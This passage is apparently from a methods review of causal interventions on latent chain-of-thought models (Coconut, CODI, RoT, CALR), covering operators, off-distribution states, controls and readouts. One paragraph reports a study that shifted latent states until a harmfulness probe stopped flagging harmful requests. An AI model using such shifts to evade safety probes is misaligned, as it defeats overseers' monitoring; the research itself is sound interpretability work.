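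Li and colleagues applied every operator to each step of the Llama-based CODI model and recorded flip rates on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Operators that substantially changed the state gave similar patterns across the steps. Weaker or noisier ones typically gave lower flip rates without changing the pattern.

This is decent evidence that the flip-rate pattern of that one model doesn't depend on using zeros. It doesn't show that the influence matrix is stable, because flip rates describe the answer after the last step, which corresponds to only 5 of the 15 cells. In the earlier four-step example, suppose another operator gave 0.05 instead of 0.40 nats for $W_{1,2}$ and 0.05 instead of 0.20 for $W_{2,3}$. The last column would stay the same, but locality would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, the value for a uniform matrix.

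Calculating the matrix with all six operators would show how much the choice of operator matters for a given model. The baseline runs are the same for every operator, so this takes 191 forward passes per question instead of 41 for one operator, plus repeats for the noisy operators.

Using zeros involves no randomness and no settings to tune. Li and colleagues argue that zeros also make comparisons between models fairer, because the strength of the intervention doesn't depend on the size of a model's hidden states. That argument is weak, because zeroing a vector moves it by its own length, which is greater in models with larger hidden states.

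Zeroing a latent step also has different effects in different models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every input, so that vector remains when the latent step is zero. In a Llama model, a zero input makes the first layer attend equally to everything the model has read so far. In CODI, zeroing a hidden state before the small extra network differs from zeroing it afterwards.

### States the model never produces

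Li and colleagues caution that strong interventions like zeroing may push the model outside its normal range of states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is hard to avoid even when every replacement value comes from a natural state.

Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disk of radius $r$, with one state at the right edge and another at the top edge. Copying the horizontal coordinate of the first into the second gives a point $r$ to the right of the center and $r$ above it. This point is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$ from the center, which is outside the disk. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates always keeps states within the natural range only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. The only convex shapes with this property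 are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

Li and colleagues overwrite the whole vector rather than some of its coordinates, but the same argument works if we treat the question and the latent steps as parts of one large state. In a deterministic model, the question and the earlier steps determine the next step. Any other value, even one copied from a natural run on another question, creates a combination that the model never produces. The choice of operator can therefore only affect how far the model departs from its normal states and how much that departure matters.

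Grant and colleagues also measured the departures in Llama models for three common methods:

- adding the difference between two average states
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a combination of a few learned features
- distributed alignment search, which swaps a learned part of one state into another.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They note that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

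A departure from natural states is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result. A departure is harmful if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts states into classes A and B. The network adds three units to get a score, and a positive score means A. The intervention shifts B states towards A by adding the difference between the two class averages. The last row isn't in their paper, but it follows from their weights.

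| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both natural Bs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first shifted B counts as an A only because unit 3 turns on, which it never does for a natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the shift had reproduced the network's normal way of recognizing A.

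The last row shows a problem with the mean operators. Both natural A states have positive scores, but their average has a score of zero, so the network doesn't classify it as an A. Averages also tend to be shorter than natural states. If all latent states have length 10 and an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, the mean of many of them has a length of about 7.

In an extended version of the example, the same shift appears harmless in one context but changes the output to a third class in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and testing it in several contexts. They don't have a general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they emphasize that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

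### Lost information or a broken model?

A large KL divergence after zeroing a latent step could mean that the step carried information the answer needed. It could also mean that the model can't cope with zeros. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, provide a striking example of the second possibility. They studied three models whose training uses pictures of written solutions to shape the latent states. RoT and their own model, CALR, use continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT uses a fixed set of codes. They replaced all the latent states at once on 300 GSM8K problems and measured the percentage of correct answers:

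| Latent states | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| From another question | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| One fixed sequence for all questions | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| Removed | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |

Replacing RoT's states with random vectors ruins its answers, but replacing them with states from another question does almost no harm. RoT therefore depends on having familiar states in those positions, but not on information about the question. An influence matrix based on random vectors would probably have high values for RoT, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of reasoning. CALR fails under every replacement, as expected if its states carry information required for the answer.

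A small effect can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues recovered 53% of the correct arithmetic steps from DLR-SFT's latent states, but the model hardly uses those states when it answers.

The replacement can also change which model appears to depend most on its latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced all six steps with their step means, and Aswal and colleagues removed the steps altogether. The accuracy losses on grade-school arithmetic, in percentage points, were:

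| Model | Step means | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 31.5 | 16.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| CODI, Llama | 25.0 | 21.1 |

The GPT-2 version of CODI loses the most with step means and the least with removal, so average content seems to be worse for it than no content. The Llama version of Coconut shows the opposite pattern, so it may depend more on having the extra steps than on their question-specific content. The two studies trained some of their models separately, which could explain part of the difference.

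No replacement is safe for every model. Random vectors ruined RoT's answers but had no detectable effect on how often Kshirsagar's chess model made legal moves. Zeros nearly eliminated the chess model's legal moves.

### Controls for the intervention

Swapping in the same latent step from another question is a good first control, because the replacement is a state that the model produces on a real input. If replacing the step with zeros gives a high KL divergence and swapping gives a low one, the step probably carries little information about the question. The result for one question depends on which other question supplies the replacement, so it is best to average over several.

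A carefully chosen donor can also be used to test for specific information, as Cywinski and colleagues did with their replacements. For the employee problem, suppose the donor question also has the answer 360, but its first intermediate result is 150 instead of 180. If the model uses the swapped result, it should answer $600 - 150 - 60 = 390$, which isn't the answer to either question.

In the CALR study, Wei and colleagues ran this kind of test on two sets of 120 problems. They replaced one block of latent states with the block from a donor and let the model recompute the later blocks. The model gave the predicted new answer 75% of the time on one set and 80% on the other. When the donor had the same intermediate result but a different final answer, 87.5% and 82.5% of the model's answers remained correct, the same rates as when they replaced the block with itself.

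KL divergence alone can't show that the answer moved to 390, so the researcher should also record the probability of the predicted answer. It also helps to compare the KL divergence for donors that have the same intermediate result with the KL divergence for donors that have a different one. Both kinds of swap disturb the model in similar ways, so the difference in KL divergence comes mostly from the intermediate result.

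The result also depends on how far the intervention moves the state. If the original state and its replacement both have length 10, the distance between them is 6.3 when their cosine similarity is 0.8 and 14.1 when it is zero. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector usually has a cosine similarity near zero with the original state, while states from two questions may be very similar. Wei and colleagues matched the length of their random vectors to that of the original states but did not match the distance moved, so part of the gap between the effects of random vectors and swaps in RoT could come from the larger change. A stricter control would move the original state in a random direction by the same distance as the swap.

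A researcher can also vary the dose by moving the state only part of the way to its replacement:

$$h_t(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,h_t + \lambda\,\tilde h_t, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Suppose the KL divergence is 0.006 nats a quarter of the way to the full replacement, 0.025 at halfway and 0.056 at three quarters. The square root of the divergence rises steadily, and continuing that trend gives about 0.10 nats for the full replacement. If the measured value is 1.9 nats, almost all of the effect comes from the last quarter. Such a jump could be a sign of a hidden pathway, although networks can also have sharp thresholds in their normal range.

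Donor states are better than zeros for this test. Each layer of a Llama model rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so moving a vector halfway to zero has almost no effect on what the first layer processes. With zeros, the curve could stay nearly flat until the vector is close to zero and then rise sharply.

By contrast, an intervention can be too small to show whether the internal states matter. Zhang and colleagues shifted internal states just far enough that a probe stopped classifying a harmful request as harmful. Across four models, this changed the response as intended in 0% to 10% of cases when they shifted Coconut's latent steps and in 12% to 58% when they shifted written reasoning. The latent steps may contain little that affects how the model responds to harmful requests, or the shift may have been large enough to change the probe's classification but too small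 to affect the model's response.

Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct check for off-distribution effects, which is to find the natural states nearest to the altered one, fit a flat surface through them and project the altered state onto it. If the altered state gives a much higher KL divergence than its projection, most of the effect comes from the part outside the natural range.

### Asking for an answer too early

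Even in the baseline run, the readout can put the model in conditions that didn't occur in training. CODI always trains with all six latent steps, so it is never trained to answer after two, as a readout at step 2 requires. Only the last column of its matrix, 5 of the 15 cells, uses the stopping point from training.

Hao and colleagues do train Coconut on shorter latent chains, but they train it to continue with the remaining written steps, not to answer immediately. If one latent step replaces each written step, then after one latent step on the employee problem the model should write 600\*10/100=60, but the readout forces "### 360". An immediate answer matches the training only once latent steps have replaced the whole written solution, which happens after the third latent step on the employee problem. Whether a readout after a given number of latent steps matches the training therefore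 depends on the length of the problem.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example of what an early readout can miss. Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the intermediate results are 30 and 40 and the answer is 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 30 is the most probable token at the second latent step and 40 at the fifth, so reading out the total after step 2 is too early for the second intermediate result to have appeared.

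In an early-stopping test on arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut first gives its final answer after an average of 3.3 steps. It sometimes changes that answer and then changes back, so it settles after an average of 4.1 steps. The Llama version settles after an average of 1.4. The same column of the matrix can therefore measure how much an intervention disrupts a tentative answer in one model and a settled answer in another.

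For Coconut, the researcher could score the next written step instead of the final answer. After one latent step, they would feed both runs "600\*10/100=60" and average the KL divergence over those tokens. This is closer to what the model learned to do, although the final stage of training may have weakened its ability to continue in writing. CODI doesn't allow this, so the last column is the safest part of its matrix.

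### Two readouts of the same state

Li and colleagues compared two readouts on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They sampled several runs per question and kept the questions that received both answers. At each latent step $t$, they calculated

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_Y(t),\, p_N(t)\big),$$

where $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of yes and no, scaled to add up to 1. The score is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and near zero when one dominates.

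With teacher forcing, the score was low at every step, as if the model had settled on one answer early. With a probe, the score was much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step. The probe scores were higher for CODI than for Coconut. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's output favors one answer before its internal states stop supporting the other.

The teacher-forced result is good evidence that the model would give a confident answer if stopped early. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because the score doesn't record which answer is more probable. A model that went from 95% yes at step 2 to 95% no at step 5 would score 0.05 at both steps.

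The probe result is harder to interpret, partly because Li and colleagues describe the probe in two ways. In the main text, they place the latent state in a fixed context and read the model's next-token probabilities. If the raw probabilities of "yes" and "no" were only 0.0002 and 0.0001, rescaling them to sum to 1 would give 67% and 33%. A state that the model couldn't interpret in that context would then look like one that supports both answers.

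In the appendix, the probe is a classifier trained at each step to predict which answer the run will end with. A classifier that finds no useful information will output about 50% for each answer, which gives the highest possible score. A high score could therefore mean that the state supports both answers or that it contains no information about either. The drop at the last step would then show that the final answer becomes easier to predict, not that the state has stopped supporting one of two answers.

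As with other probes, testing whether the model uses this information would require changing the state, for example by moving it in the direction the probe associates with "no".

The gap between the readouts also matters for the influence matrix, which relies on teacher forcing. Suppose an intervention removes most of a state's remaining support for "no". The teacher-forced probability of "yes" might rise from 0.98 to 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.004 nats. The probe's estimate might rise from 0.60 to 0.95, a divergence of 0.56 nats. The matrix would show almost no effect, although the change in the state could affect the answer if later steps drew on it.
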